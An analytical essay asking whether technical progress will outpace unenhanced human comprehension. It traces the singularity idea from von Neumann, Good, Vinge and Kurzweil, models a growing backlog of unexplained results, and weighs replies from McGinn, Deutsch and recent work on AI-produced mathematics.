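# Will technical progress outrun unenhanced human comprehension? Why the prediction is hard to test, and what past cases suggest

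## The prediction and where it comes from

The technological singularity is a supposed future period in which machines, or people merged with machines, become so much more capable than today's humans that human life changes beyond recognition. Computer scientists, science-fiction writers and futurists have discussed the idea since the middle of the twentieth century. One of their many varied forecasts about it is that, from some point on, people with unaugmented minds will be unable to follow technical progress.

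In the comprehension prediction, following progress can mean foreseeing a development, checking it, explaining it, using and extending it, or directing it. A person might manage some of these but not others. An unenhanced human is a person with an unaugmented mind, though writers disagree about whether someone who works with outside tools, such as an AI assistant, still counts as unenhanced.

### A conversation, and a machine that designs machines

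Histories of the idea usually begin with John von Neumann, a mathematician who helped to found computer science. In the memorial article *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with him about the acceleration of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form. Later writers print this as a quotation from von Neumann, but Ulam did not put it in quotation marks, as he did the sentence just before, and he left open which of the two men had said it. Ulam (1957) described the first draft as "written in haste" and still uncorrected when he sent it to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer.

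The remark, whoever made it, is about human affairs, not understanding. People could watch their way of life end and know exactly why. Three pages later, Ulam reports something closer to the comprehension prediction. In one of his last articles, von Neumann regretted that no one person could any longer have more than a passing knowledge of more than a third of pure mathematics. But he was describing what one person could know in the 1950s, when mathematicians as a group still knew all of it.

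The statistician I. J. Good supplied the mechanism for this prediction in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one such activity, the machine could design a better machine, which could do the same again. In the resulting "intelligence explosion", human intelligence "would be left far behind". Good expected to understand the first of these machines at least in part, through a theory of how groups of brain cells work together. About the later ones, designed by machines, he asked "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

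A few pages later, Good wrote that the machine should handle ordinary language well, so that its instructor can teach it rapidly and it can later teach the instructor rapidly. This gives some reason to doubt the prediction, because people could still understand a machine that outthinks them if it explains itself well. But Good also wrote that nobody can learn more than ten million statements in a lifetime, which works out to about 390 a day over seventy years. He gave no derivation for the limit.

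The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge linked Good's scenario to the word "singularity". In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he argued that the cause would be the creation of minds greater than human ones, by any of four routes: artificial intelligence, computer networks that "wake up", very close links between people and computers, or biological improvement of the brain. Past that point, he wrote, "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Vinge thought that fast progress without superhuman minds would produce only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He set this possibility aside, but such a glut would already mean that people had failed to keep up with technical progress, and ordinary human inventors could bring it about.

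He kept the ideas apart in later work too. In notes for a talk, Vinge (2005) listed several things to compare with the Singularity. One was the notion that progress may become "incomprehensibly complex and rapid", for which he pointed to Ulam's article. He thought the closest analogy was perhaps the rise of humankind among the animals.

### Kurzweil's version

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil states the prediction most plainly. His "law of accelerating returns" is the thesis that each stage of technology supplies the tools for the next, so that progress grows exponentially. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he writes that progress will become "so fast that it will rupture our ability to follow it". He adds that there is clearly a point at which unenhanced humans cannot think fast enough to keep up.

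Four years later, Kurzweil (2005) repeated that question and answer almost word for word but qualified his claim of a rupture. In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, he wrote that growth rates will "still be finite" but so extreme that the changes will appear to tear the fabric of history, at least from "the perspective of unenhanced biological humanity".

The qualification matters more than its placing suggests, and a little mathematics shows why. In a survey of the field, Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, discusses a simple equation for the growth of knowledge X:

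X′(t) = g·X(t)^φ

Here X′ is the rate of growth, g is a positive constant, and φ sets how strongly existing knowledge speeds up the search for more. If φ is greater than 1, X reaches infinity at a finite date, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense. If φ equals 1, growth is exponential and X is finite at every date. Kurzweil's curves are exponential, sometimes with an exponent that itself grows exponentially, and they also stay finite at every date. A rupture appears only when someone compares such a curve with the rate at which a person can take things in and assumes, as the word "unenhanced" implies, that this rate stays fixed.

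Kurzweil expects people to merge with their technology and become far more intelligent, so that only those who remain unenhanced will be unable to keep up. In the 1980s he found it hard to see past the arrival of superhuman machines, but by 2001 he thought that human brains already had enough power of abstraction to say meaningful things about life after the Singularity.

Kurzweil has since restated the claim in softer words. In the introduction to his 2024 book, *The Singularity is Nearer*, he explains that he uses the metaphor because it captures "our inability to comprehend such a radical shift with our current level of intelligence". He adds in the next sentence that people will enhance their cognition quickly enough to adapt. He again denies that rates of change become infinite. The new wording refers to the shift as a whole rather than the stream of technical progress, and to "our current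 level of intelligence" rather than "unenhanced". I don't think these small differences matter much, because under either wording, a person who stays at today's level would be unable to understand what is going on.

What counts as enhancement is less clear. Kurzweil writes of *biological* humanity and has in mind brains joined directly to computers. Vinge's standard in 1993 was broader. He counted every improvement in access to information as, in some sense, an increase over natural intelligence, and guessed that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. By that standard, most working scientists have been enhanced for decades.

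### Three claims under one word

The texts above use "singularity" to mean different things, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky complained that these meanings were often mixed together. Yudkowsky (2007) sorted the discussion into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong one.

The core claim of accelerating change is that advances in technology speed up further advances, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. In the strong form of the claim, progress follows curves so smooth that we can use them to predict fairly precisely when future inventions will arrive.

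*The event horizon*, a term from black hole physics, here means a limit on foresight. Minds better than ours will make a future different in kind from anything so far, and the strong claim is that we cannot predict that future at all.

*The intelligence explosion* is the loop Good described, in which intelligence produces technology that improves intelligence. The strong claim is that each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, until the process reaches physical limits.

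Yudkowsky observed that the core claims support one another, while the strong ones tend to conflict. Extending today's computing trends past the arrival of smarter-than-human machines contradicts the strong event horizon, on which nobody can predict what happens after that point. It also contradicts the strong intelligence explosion, on which progress then runs faster than the old trend. Sandberg counted nine meanings of "singularity" in the literature, found the same three main groupings, and noted that Vinge's own essay mixes several meanings.

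Neither list includes the comprehension prediction as a separate item. It can be combined with any of the three schools, and its meaning depends on which one. Combined with accelerating change, it says that discoveries will arrive faster than anyone can study them, though each might be quite ordinary. Kurzweil's 2001 sentence is an example. Combined with the event horizon, it is about what people can foresee, which is Vinge's main concern, and a person who failed to foresee an invention may still understand it once it exists. Combined with the intelligence explosion, it says that the discoveries themselves may be beyond human understanding, which was the worry in Good's question, because they come from minds working on principles that humans may not have.

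So evidence against one form of the prediction may not weaken another. In Sandberg's "linear takeover" model, human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises along a straight line, Y(t) = a + bt, so machines surpass humans without any acceleration. Proof that technical progress is not speeding up would badly damage Kurzweil's argument but hardly affect Good's.

### The dates, and what the authors expected to see

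All three authors who predicted a superhuman intelligence put dates on it.

| Author | Event | Date | What people would observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | An ultraintelligent machine | More probable than not within the twentieth century | By about 1980, feats by people working very closely with machines, likely to attract large grants |
| Vinge | Greater-than-human intelligence | Between 2005 and 2030 | Automation of higher and higher-level jobs; ideas spreading ever faster; then a change faster than any earlier technical revolution, which may surprise even the researchers involved |
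| Kurzweil | People merge with AI | Around 2045 | Computers that pass for human in conversation by the end of the 2020s; later, minds with millions of times their biological computing power |

Good's date, given in a sentence that Vinge quotes, passed without the machine being built. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. Asked in *The Technological Singularity* whether things were on schedule, Vinge (2010) stood by those years, provided no catastrophe intervened. Kurzweil reaffirmed his date of 2045 in his 2024 book.

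To his credit, Vinge also described observable signs that would count against his prediction. In 1993 he wrote that if the Singularity was not going to happen, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers would be unable to automate the increasingly complex work of design. In 2005 he added two more signs, failing software projects and weak demand for faster hardware.

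But every date in the table belongs to a machine or a merger. No author gave a year by which unenhanced specialists would fail to understand some stated portion of new work. The arrival of a superhuman machine would not settle the matter either, since Good's machine might turn out to be an excellent teacher. One of Vinge's symptoms even points the wrong way for the comprehension prediction. He thought that radical ideas, which once took decades to reach the wider culture, were by 1993 taking about eighteen months, and he read this as the Singularity coming closer. On its face it describes people absorbing ideas faster than before. (He allowed that it might only be his own imagination fading with age.)

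Kurzweil's 2045 date also has the difficulty Yudkowsky described. Kurzweil expects machines to reach human level by 2029 and, according to the publisher's summary of his 2024 book, to vastly exceed human abilities during the 2030s. To arrive at 2045, he therefore has to extrapolate the old trends through years in which, if the other two schools are right, those trends no longer hold.

### Making the claim decidable

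*The Prophet*, The New Republic's review of the 2024 book, called Kurzweil's Singularity "somewhat hard to pin down by design". Whether or not the vagueness is deliberate, the standard remedy is to operationalise the claim, which means replacing it with one that a stated observation can decide. Suppose a friend predicts that next winter will be harsh. In March you may disagree about whether she was right, because she remembers the snow and you remember the mild weeks. If she had predicted that the average temperature at the local weather station from December to February would be below zero, the station's records would have settled the question.

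Resolution criteria are rules, set in advance, for deciding which observations would make a forecast true or false. For a temperature forecast, they also cover who reads the thermometer and what happens if the weather station closes. Kurzweil has published such rules for a wager on the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, but he gives none in the passages where he predicts that people will be unable to keep up with technical progress.

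The usual wording combines two predictions that need to be separated. On the speed version, results will come too fast to absorb, although a competent person could master any one of them given time. On the depth version, some results will be beyond unenhanced people at any pace. Vinge made much the same distinction between kinds of machine. A "weakly superhuman" mind is a human-like mind running very fast, while a "strongly superhuman" one differs in more than clock speed. He asked readers to imagine a dog's mind running at very high speed, and doubted that a thousand years of a dog's experience would produce any human insight.

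The two versions imply different outcomes if discovery paused. If the problem is speed, people would catch up and the backlog would shrink. If it is depth, some results would remain beyond them however long they worked. The distinction is less clear for a result whose explanation takes twenty million statements, each of them easy. No step is deep, but by Good's estimate no one could live long enough to learn them all, though two people might manage half each. Whether that pair has understood the result depends on whether "unenhanced humans" means each person alone or all of them together, which the prediction does not specify.

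## The argument: progress speeds up and human learning does not

Kurzweil comes closest to arguing in full for the speed version of the comprehension prediction, though he leaves several steps unstated. Written out, the argument has five premises:

1. The number of new results each year grows exponentially.
2. A person absorbs results at a roughly fixed rate, because reading speed, working memory, training time and lifespan hardly change.
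3. The number of people available to absorb results grows more slowly than the number of results.
4. Each new result takes about as much effort to absorb as earlier ones did.
5. People who leave most new results unabsorbed are not following progress.

The first four premises imply that technical progress will eventually produce results faster than people can learn them, and that the backlog of unlearned results will then keep growing. If the fifth premise also holds, this backlog means that people can no longer follow technical progress.

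Kurzweil supports the premise that output is growing with a history of milestones. He plots the time between major events, from the two billion years between the origin of life and the first cells to the fourteen years between the personal computer and the World Wide Web. The intervals shrink steadily, including when he combines fifteen lists of key events. He concludes that the rate of fundamental change in technical approach doubles every decade. But people picked these milestones in hindsight, and one every few years is easy to absorb, so supporting the premise requires a count of ordinary results.

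The evidence from mathematics is more direct. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) describes a controlled test called First Proof, in which mathematicians set ten research problems whose solutions had never appeared online. For seven of the ten, expert referees accepted at least one solution from the four AI systems tested, at a computing cost of tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. At that price, AI could produce many proofs quickly. Tao warns that most other evidence lacks such controls, and that people announce successes but not failures. For his own argument, he asks readers to assume, but not necessarily believe, that AI will soon do a reasonable share of research mathematics.

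Kurzweil defends the idea of a fixed human learning rate by comparing the brain with electronic circuits. The brain's basic operations are several million times slower, so he infers that people have very little "bandwidth" for new information. This inference is loose, since he also credits the brain with a hundred trillion connections working at once, and the speed of a single neuron is a poor guide to how long it takes to learn a theorem. In TNO's *David Deutsch on the development and application of AI* (2022), the interviewer suggested to David Deutsch, the physicist who founded the field of quantum computation, that people process about 50 bits a second at the cognitive level. At that rate, someone awake for sixteen hours a day would take in about nine gigabytes in seventy years. Deutsch thought the true rate was higher, because the brain does some things in parallel, but still far below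 a billion bits a second. We can't work out from either figure how many results a person can absorb, because that depends on how many bits a result takes.

Training time is easier to determine. In *The Industrialization of Research*, Jeannot (2026) notes that researchers go through undergraduate, graduate and doctoral study, and may then produce knowledge and train others for thirty years. So a field that runs short of qualified readers cannot quickly train more. Jeannot also worries that if AI does in hours what a doctoral student does in three years, institutions may take on fewer students. The capacity to absorb research would then fall as output rose, which is worse than the argument assumes.

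### A model of the backlog

A small model shows how these premises work together. It is an illustration, with invented numbers, and it treats all results as equally important. Let output in year t be

r(t) = r0·e^(gt)

where r0 is the output in year zero and g is the growth rate. Let a be the number of results that people can explain each year, where explaining a result means that specialists can say why it holds and defend their account under questioning. While output is below a, people explain everything. Once output exceeds a, the explained share of new results is

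a / r(t) = (a / r0)·e^(−gt)

Suppose a field produces 100 verified results (ones that pass a reliable check) in year zero and doubles its output every year. Its specialists can explain 200 results a year.

| Year | New results | Explained that year | Explained share of new results | Backlog at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% | 0 |
| 1 | 200 | 200 | 100% | 0 |
| 2 | 400 | 200 | 50% | 200 |
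| 3 | 800 | 200 | 25% | 800 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 200 | 12.5% | 2,200 |
| 5 | 3,200 | 200 | about 6% | 5,200 |

Within four years, the field's specialists go from explaining every new result to explaining about one in sixteen, although they work as hard as ever. If discovery stopped after year five, they would need 26 years to explain the results left over.

The growth rate matters more than the capacity. Multiplying the capacity a by m delays the start of the backlog by ln(m)/g years. In the example, doubling the specialists' capacity delays it by one year, and a tenfold increase delays it by a little over three. If output doubled every decade instead, which is Kurzweil's figure for fundamental changes, the fall from 100% to 6% would take forty years, and the tenfold increase would delay the backlog by thirty-three. A person could therefore accept every premise and, without knowing the growth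 rate, still not know whether to expect a crisis or a slow decline over a career.

The model also has only one queue, whereas Tao describes a pipeline with five stages. Someone generates a proof, someone verifies it, someone writes it up clearly, other mathematicians digest and accept it, and finally the field works it into the settled theory that textbooks teach. AI has already sped up the first two stages in many cases, helped by proof assistants such as Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The last stage is the slowest, and AI tools can do the least to speed it up. Tao therefore expects several backlogs: proofs waiting for a check, checked proofs waiting for a readable account, papers waiting for referees, and published results waiting for a place in the theory. Faster checking would therefore barely change *a*, because the slowest stage comes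 later.

### Compression

The most important objection to the argument denies the fourth premise, that each result takes about as much effort as the last. A student who learns the general formula for quadratic equations does not have to learn to solve each one separately. If each explanation covers k results, people can absorb a·k results a year, and the explained share becomes a·k / r(t). This share does not fall if k grows as fast as output. In the example, if k starts at 1 and doubles every year, the specialists keep up indefinitely. If k doubles every two years, they still fall behind, but they explain about 35% of new results in year five instead of 6%.

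*Compression is all you need* (Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues, 2026) argues that such savings distinguish the mathematics people care about from the far larger body of other valid deductions. Its simplest example is writing numbers. Recording 999,999 as a tally takes 999,999 strokes. Adding just five symbols, for ten, a hundred and so on up to a hundred thousand, reduces this to 54 marks, nine each of the stroke and the five new symbols.

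They then looked for the same pattern in Mathlib, a library of hundreds of thousands of definitions and theorems written in Lean. They compared each entry's written length with its length after every defined term was replaced by its definition, down to primitive symbols. The written length stayed about the same however many layers of definitions an entry rested on, while the expanded length roughly doubled with each layer. The longest entry expanded to about 10^104 symbols.

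This is good evidence that mathematics compresses, but it does not show that k can keep pace with output. The expanded length counts a lemma again every time something uses it, so most of those 10^104 symbols must be repetition. The study also compares layers of definition rather than years, so it doesn't measure how quickly explanations have come to cover more results. If each layer took a fixed time to learn, learning time would grow only in proportion to depth. That would be a huge saving, but eventually a career would be too short to learn them all.

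Mathlib is also a selected sample, since it holds mathematics that people found and thought worth keeping, and future machine output may be different. Aksenov and colleagues prove that when the symbols in a string cannot be reordered, adding even a fairly large number of new names shortens the hardest cases by at most a constant factor. They suspect that formal mathematics as a whole is closer to this case. They want AI agents to keep to the parts where compression is possible, but a company that only wants a proof that passes the check has no particular reason to follow this advice.

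Early evidence suggests that AI systems leave much of the possible compression undone in the proofs they write. A Lean proof can be compressed by stating a repeated argument once, as a lemma, and then citing it. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) measures how much of this possible compression various collections of proofs achieve. Mathlib achieves 73% and human research code 61%. The AI-written proofs have more compression available, two to four times as much as Mathlib on one measure, and OpenAI's proofs achieve a smaller share of it. Length alone doesn't explain the difference, because among proofs above a modest size, Mathlib does better in every size band. But the measure captures only repetition. It would miss a general theorem that replaces twenty special ones, the kind of compression that would help readers most.

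*A software infrastructure proposal for mathematical research with AI agents* (2026) reports a similar observation by Tao, that agents write much longer proofs than a person would and rarely find a way to make them readable on their own. If so, k depends partly on people rewriting the proofs, and their time is already the scarce resource in the model.

### More readers, better tools, fewer results

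One could also reject the third premise by adding people and dividing the work among them. If a field counts as following progress when each specialist understands a part of it, then a grows with the number of specialists. But a field whose output doubles every year would need to double its staff every year, and each recruit takes years to train. Jeannot claims that no community of human reviewers could evaluate ten times the current volume of publications. He gives no calculation, but output that doubles every year grows tenfold in a little over three years.

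AI assistants might help each person learn faster, which would contradict the second premise. Tao expects AI to get much better at writing up proofs, but he thinks a proof can be too polished. Human authors leave signs of where they struggled, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, and readers can use these to see where to slow down. Without them, a text may be easy to read but hard to learn from. As a young mathematician, Tao came to understand how Jean Bourgain thought by struggling through his papers, and he covered at least one page with frustrated notes. An assistant that spares readers this struggle might also reduce how much they learn. Even if assistants do speed up learning, it is disputed whether a person who depends on one is still unenhanced.

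People could also ignore most results and explain only the important ones, which would make the fifth premise false. In year five of the example, the specialists explain 200 of 3,200 new results. If everything else depends on those 200, it seems odd to say that the specialists have lost track of their field. *A software infrastructure proposal for mathematical research with AI agents* recommends that a research group's software help it choose what deserves attention. But someone has to judge which results matter before anyone has understood them. Tao would let AI filter out incoherent or poorly checked papers, but doesn't think it can replace human referees. If AI also chose the 200, the specialists would understand the results they read but would have to trust that it had picked the important ones.

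*Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) accepts that human bandwidth will be the bottleneck even when AI is arbitrarily powerful, yet predicts that human mathematics will flourish. It argues that mathematics is so large that AI agents, however many there are, will always leave directions for people to explore. That may well be true, but a person can happily explore one area of mathematics while falling further behind on the rest.

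Finally, output might stop growing exponentially, which would make the first premise false. Kurzweil concedes that people sometimes extrapolate too aggressively, as in the Internet bubble of 1997–2000, though he thinks the underlying technology kept growing smoothly throughout. Even if growth stopped, a backlog would keep rising in a straight line for as long as output stayed above *a*.

### Truths closed to human minds

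The argument so far concerns results that someone could master with enough time. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) discusses a 166-page proof by an OpenAI system that, as far as anyone knows, no one has read in full, though people presumably could. The essay's greater concern is the next step, proofs so alien and tangled that no human mind could understand them in a single life. That is still a limit of time, whereas an argument based purely on depth would need results that a person could not understand even in a thousand years.

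The philosopher Colin McGinn described how some results could be beyond human understanding. *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (McGinn, 1989) calls a type of mind "cognitively closed" to a property or theory if the ways it forms concepts don't allow it to grasp that property or theory. A monkey may be able to grasp things that a rat cannot, and humans may be able to grasp things that a monkey cannot. McGinn sees no guarantee that humans can grasp everything. He imagines a mind that can form ideas only by copying what it perceives. It could never form the concept of an atom, so it could never explain the things we explain with atoms, though it might notice that something needed explaining.

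His own candidate for a closed truth is whatever property of the brain makes it conscious. He is sure that some natural property does this, but argues that we cannot find it through introspection, which shows us our conscious states but not how they depend on the brain. He admits that the long failure to solve the problem is "suggestive, but scarcely conclusive". He also mentions that John Locke thought the true science of matter would always be beyond us, which is an awkward precedent because Locke now seems to have been wrong.

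Engineers can build faster chips without explaining consciousness, so McGinn's example doesn't by itself support a prediction about technical progress. Such a prediction also requires two claims that McGinn doesn't argue for: that another kind of mind, presumably an artificial one, could reach theories that humans can't, and that technology will come to depend on those theories.

Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, define closure more precisely and criticise McGinn's use of it. They say closure must come from the mind itself, hold in principle, and be complete. A backlog of things people never learn for lack of time, interest or resources is therefore not closure, however large it is. They object that McGinn confuses having a true theory with grasping it intuitively. He shows at most that the link between brain and mind baffles us, and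 we might have the correct theory of it and still be baffled.

This objection to McGinn seems right, but it does little to ease the worry about comprehension. Jeannot fears exactly this kind of true theory that nobody can grasp, a model that predicts experiments with extraordinary accuracy but makes sense to no one. Computers make such a theory easier to imagine. Riegler (1998), in *The end of science*, describes "externalized deductions", reasoning that scientists hand over to a machine, and a deduction can be correct even if no one can say why its conclusion holds. Still, comprehension in the sense the prediction uses may not require an intuitive grasp. A specialist might explain a theory and defend it under questioning without ever finding it intuitive.

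*The end of science?* (2020) tries to shift the burden of proof to anyone who calls a problem permanently mysterious. It argues that people can combine mind-extending tools without any fixed limit, so the person making this claim should show that no possible combination would bring us closer to a solution. But if the combinations never run out, nobody could show this, even about a problem we really could never solve.

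### Deutsch's reply, and what it leaves standing

Deutsch (2019) rejects the depth version altogether. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, he argues that all thinking is computation, and that any computer with a universal set of basic operations can carry out the computations of any other. He concludes that human brains can think anything an artificial mind can, subject only to limits of speed and memory. On his view, people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that can be explained.

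The forum discussion *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* quotes Deutsch's reply, in his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, to the astronomer Martin Rees, who suggested that parts of reality may be beyond our understanding, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replies that if Rees means our brains are too slow or too small, we can use computers, as we have long used pencil and paper. But if Rees means that we lack some quality other minds have, Deutsch thinks he is claiming that the world is not explicable, which in Deutsch's view amounts to appealing to the supernatural.

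The second half of this reply is weaker than the first. McGinn had already pointed out that closure is a fact about a mind, not about the world. Monkeys cannot conceive of electrons, but that does not make electrons supernatural. Deutsch therefore has to show that humans differ from monkeys in the relevant way, and he relies on the difference between brains and the programs they run. In Patel's interview *David Deutsch*, he guesses that even an ape's brain could run a human mind after intricate changes to its neurons. If so, the ape's limits come mostly from its program. Deutsch's further claim, that humans already have a program with no such limits, is the one in dispute. One participant in the forum discussion objected that humans could not think of an example of something they cannot think of, so our failure to find examples proves little.

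Another participant doubted that running a computation is the same as understanding it. With unlimited paper and time, a person could calculate an enormous number by following rules without knowing what it meant. In reply, someone pointed out that Deutsch does not equate the two, since he treats a universal explainer as more than a universal computer. On that view, the well-established mathematics of universal computers does not prove that people are universal explainers.

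Even if Deutsch is right, his reply does not answer the speed version of the argument, because he accepts that speed and memory limit us. The specialists in the example could understand any of the results, but they would still explain only 200 of 3,200 in year five. Deutsch tells Patel that we could not solve some route-planning problems in the age of the universe. He also mentions a friend who would like to speak Mandarin but never will, because he won't want it enough to learn it, though nothing in his brain prevents it. Specialists could fall behind their field in the same way, never learning most of its results even though they could understand any of them.

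Deutsch's answer on speed is that if someone builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, we can use the same technology to speed up our own thinking. But the prediction is about unenhanced people, and anyone who did that would be enhanced. His answer helps unenhanced people only if "technology" means outside tools, such as the pencil and paper in his reply to Rees, and if those tools speed up explanation as well as calculation. In the TNO interview he said that people work from understanding rather than by checking every option, which suggests that compression is the better hope. Deutsch and Kurzweil both expect people to keep up with faster computers by adding hardware to their brains, and neither explains how someone who refused it would manage.

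## What following progress can mean, and how each meaning is measured

Whether unenhanced people could follow technical progress depends on whether following means predicting what a technique will do, checking that it did so, using it, directing its use, or explaining why it works. In an operation in 1900, people could do the first four with ether. The anaesthetist could predict that it would put the patient to sleep, check that it had, and use it well enough for the surgeon to work, while the patient could direct its use by agreeing to the operation or refusing it. But nobody could fully explain why ether worked. Heidari and Mohseni (2026) note in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* that doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without a complete account of its mechanism, and that lithium, a psychiatric drug, still lacks one.

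### Foreseeing a result

Foreseeing a result means saying what it will be, or at least how likely it is, before it arrives. Vinge expected people to lose this ability once minds greater than ours do the inventing, and he compared people facing such minds to goldfish facing people.

Chess illustrates a stricter form of the idea. An ordinary player who could always predict the next move of Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, could play those moves herself and win as often as he does. Since she can't play that well, she can't predict all his moves. Likewise, anyone who could predict a new machine in full detail would already have its design.

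This reasoning is sound, but it only rules out predicting the moves. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky explains that he would guess the same move for Kasparov as for a lesser grandmaster, since in both cases he can only guess whatever looks best to him. He can still predict who will win without foreseeing any of the moves. In *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence*, a forum thread about the essay, one reader replied that this is nothing special, because no one can predict a coin toss either, yet everyone knows that many tosses will come out about half heads. A commenter on the original post argued that the odds of each bounce are enough to predict that a pinball will reach the bottom of the machine, but that to predict the result of Kasparov's game, you have to know that he is trying to win.

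If that's right, people who know what a superior mind wants could foresee much of what it will achieve. Without that knowledge, they could infer from its skill only that it will probably get what it wants.

People who mostly shared Vinge's interests gave his claim its closest examination in 1998. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson explains that he invited 34 people to comment because conversations about the Singularity rarely stayed on one topic long enough to test it. Thirteen commented, and Vinge replied. Anyone could then join a two-week debate on the Extropians email list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technology.

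Hanson, an economist, objected to the goldfish comparison, arguing that goldfish fail to understand us mainly because they can't think abstractly at all. He thought a creature that can think abstractly should be able to understand a better mind at least in general terms, though perhaps slowly. Vinge conceded that he had no "killer argument" against this, only intuitions, some based on comparing superhuman minds with large networks of computers.

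The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that if nobody can know anything useful about the world after the Singularity, as the claim says, then nobody has any reason to try to make it turn out well. He thought people could predict quite a lot about that world from the values a superintelligence's creators gave it. The physicist Michael Nielsen objected to the word "unpredictable" because a forecast can be useful without being certain. Nobody could be certain who would win the 1996 American presidential election, but anyone could see that Clinton was much more likely to win than Dole. Nielsen also thought physics would let us rule some things out, such as signals that travel faster than light, however clever the machines became.

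In the emails of Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), the programmer Hal Finney observed that butterflies avoid large animals, including people, and that some people do want to catch them. The butterflies' picture of us is crude, but it is right about the part that concerns them. People might likewise predict some of what superior minds do without getting close to understanding their thoughts. The comparison supports a claim about prediction better than one about comprehension, since Finney doubts that the butterfly understands anything.

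Vinge retreated to a milder claim, that progress made by superhuman minds would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. He kept the stronger version as an intuition, though he had also come to find a more level-headed view plausible. Hanson gave up, complaining that Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would come when superhumans did. His complaint has some merit, because without a way to measure how understandable an advance is, nobody can tell whether it is less understandable than earlier ones.

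People can fail to foresee something and still understand it easily afterwards. A message in a 1998 email thread, *Re: The Singularity*, argues that people in 1798 could not predict 1898, and people in 1898 could not predict 1998, but that whatever happens next will very probably be explainable to us once it has happened. Nobody in 1798 foresaw the telephone, yet children now learn at school how it works. People can also predict events they do not understand. Babylonian astronomers predicted lunar eclipses from the pattern of earlier ones without knowing what caused them.

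One could measure foresight by giving specialists a list of open problems, asking how likely each is to be solved within the year, and checking whether their forecasts are better than giving every problem the same chance. A single bad year would prove little, because people have always been poor at this. To support Vinge, the forecasts would have to get worse over time, and even then they would be evidence only about foresight. To test whether the specialists could understand the year's results, one would have to give them the solutions and question them about what they had read.

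### Checking it

Checking a result means finding out whether it is correct without taking someone's word for it. This can be far easier than finding the result. If a computer finds the two factors of a thirty-digit number, anyone can check the answer by multiplying them on paper, even without knowing how the program found them or being able to find them by hand.

She can also check that something is true without learning why. Heidari, a computer scientist, and Mohseni, a philosopher, say this happens in mathematics when someone goes through a proof line by line. The reader sees that each step follows from the one before and knows that the theorem holds, but could not tell a colleague why.

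Researchers can measure how well reviewers check results by adding known errors to a batch and counting how many the reviewers catch. They also need to count the correct results that the reviewers reject, since a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every error.

Computers now do much of the checking in mathematics. When Lean accepts a proof, it establishes that the formal statement follows from the definitions. Someone still has to read that statement and decide whether it expresses what the mathematicians meant, because Lean will also accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. This usually takes much less reading than the proof would, so people might keep up with checking long after they had fallen behind on everything else.

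In other fields, people often check the source instead of the result. Jeannot gives the example of chess engines, whose moves even the strongest grandmasters sometimes can't explain. Players trust these moves because the engine wins. This works well in chess, where every game has an undisputed outcome. It works less well for a machine that proposes theories because, as Heidari and Mohseni warn, a good record in familiar areas does not guarantee that it will be right in new ones.

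### Explaining why it holds

Most writers who worry about comprehension seem to have explanation in mind. Heidari and Mohseni give the most careful account of it, and they do so on an assumption that favours the machines. They suppose that AI does the central work of science better than people do, with fewer mistakes, less bias and less effort, and ask why people should then do any science at all. Their answer is that science exists partly to give human communities a lasting understanding of the world. They divide this understanding into three abilities:

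- *Comprehension*: people can explain what a result claims, what it assumes, how its discoverers reached it and where it stops applying.
- *Critical assessment*: people can challenge the result and reject it if they have to.
- *Capability retention*: the community keeps the necessary skills and does not come to depend wholly on one AI system.

They think heavy use of AI most easily erodes the second and third. A student might give a good account of a proof that an AI system explained to her, and still miss the mistake in a version with a broken step.

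Heidari and Mohseni then distinguish *verified* findings from *understood* ones, a distinction similar to the one between verified and explained results in the backlog model. Successful replication and formal proof both count as verification, but a finding is understood only if members of the community can explain, defend and contest it. In October 2026, OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model, many of them with proofs that Lean can check. By this definition, those results are only verified until people work out why they hold. Heidari and Mohseni expect the share of findings that are understood to fall if AI output grows faster than people can absorb it, as in the backlog model.

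They don't propose to hold verified findings back until someone understands them. They offer four rules for living with the gap:

1. A paper that reports an AI-found result states whether any human can explain why it holds.
2. An argument that relies on a finding nobody understands says so.
3. Funders pay researchers to turn verified findings into understood ones, and universities give them credit for it.
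4. This work starts with the findings whose failure would be costly or hard to reverse, those that many others depend on, and those that bear on what research is for.

In an emergency, such as when a faster result would save many lives, they would even let researchers skip the work of understanding. The stakes would have to be exceptional, and a democratic process would have to approve the exception. The researchers would disclose it, and explaining their results later would take priority.

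The first rule would help test the comprehension prediction, because a field that followed it could count its labels each year and track the share of results that are explained. Heidari and Mohseni accept that understanding comes in degrees, so someone must decide how much is enough for the label. The second rule also matters, because the explained share alone can overstate how well a field is keeping up. If authors can explain 95 of a field's 100 new results, but 60 of those 95 rely on a lemma that nobody can explain, the explained share is still 95%.

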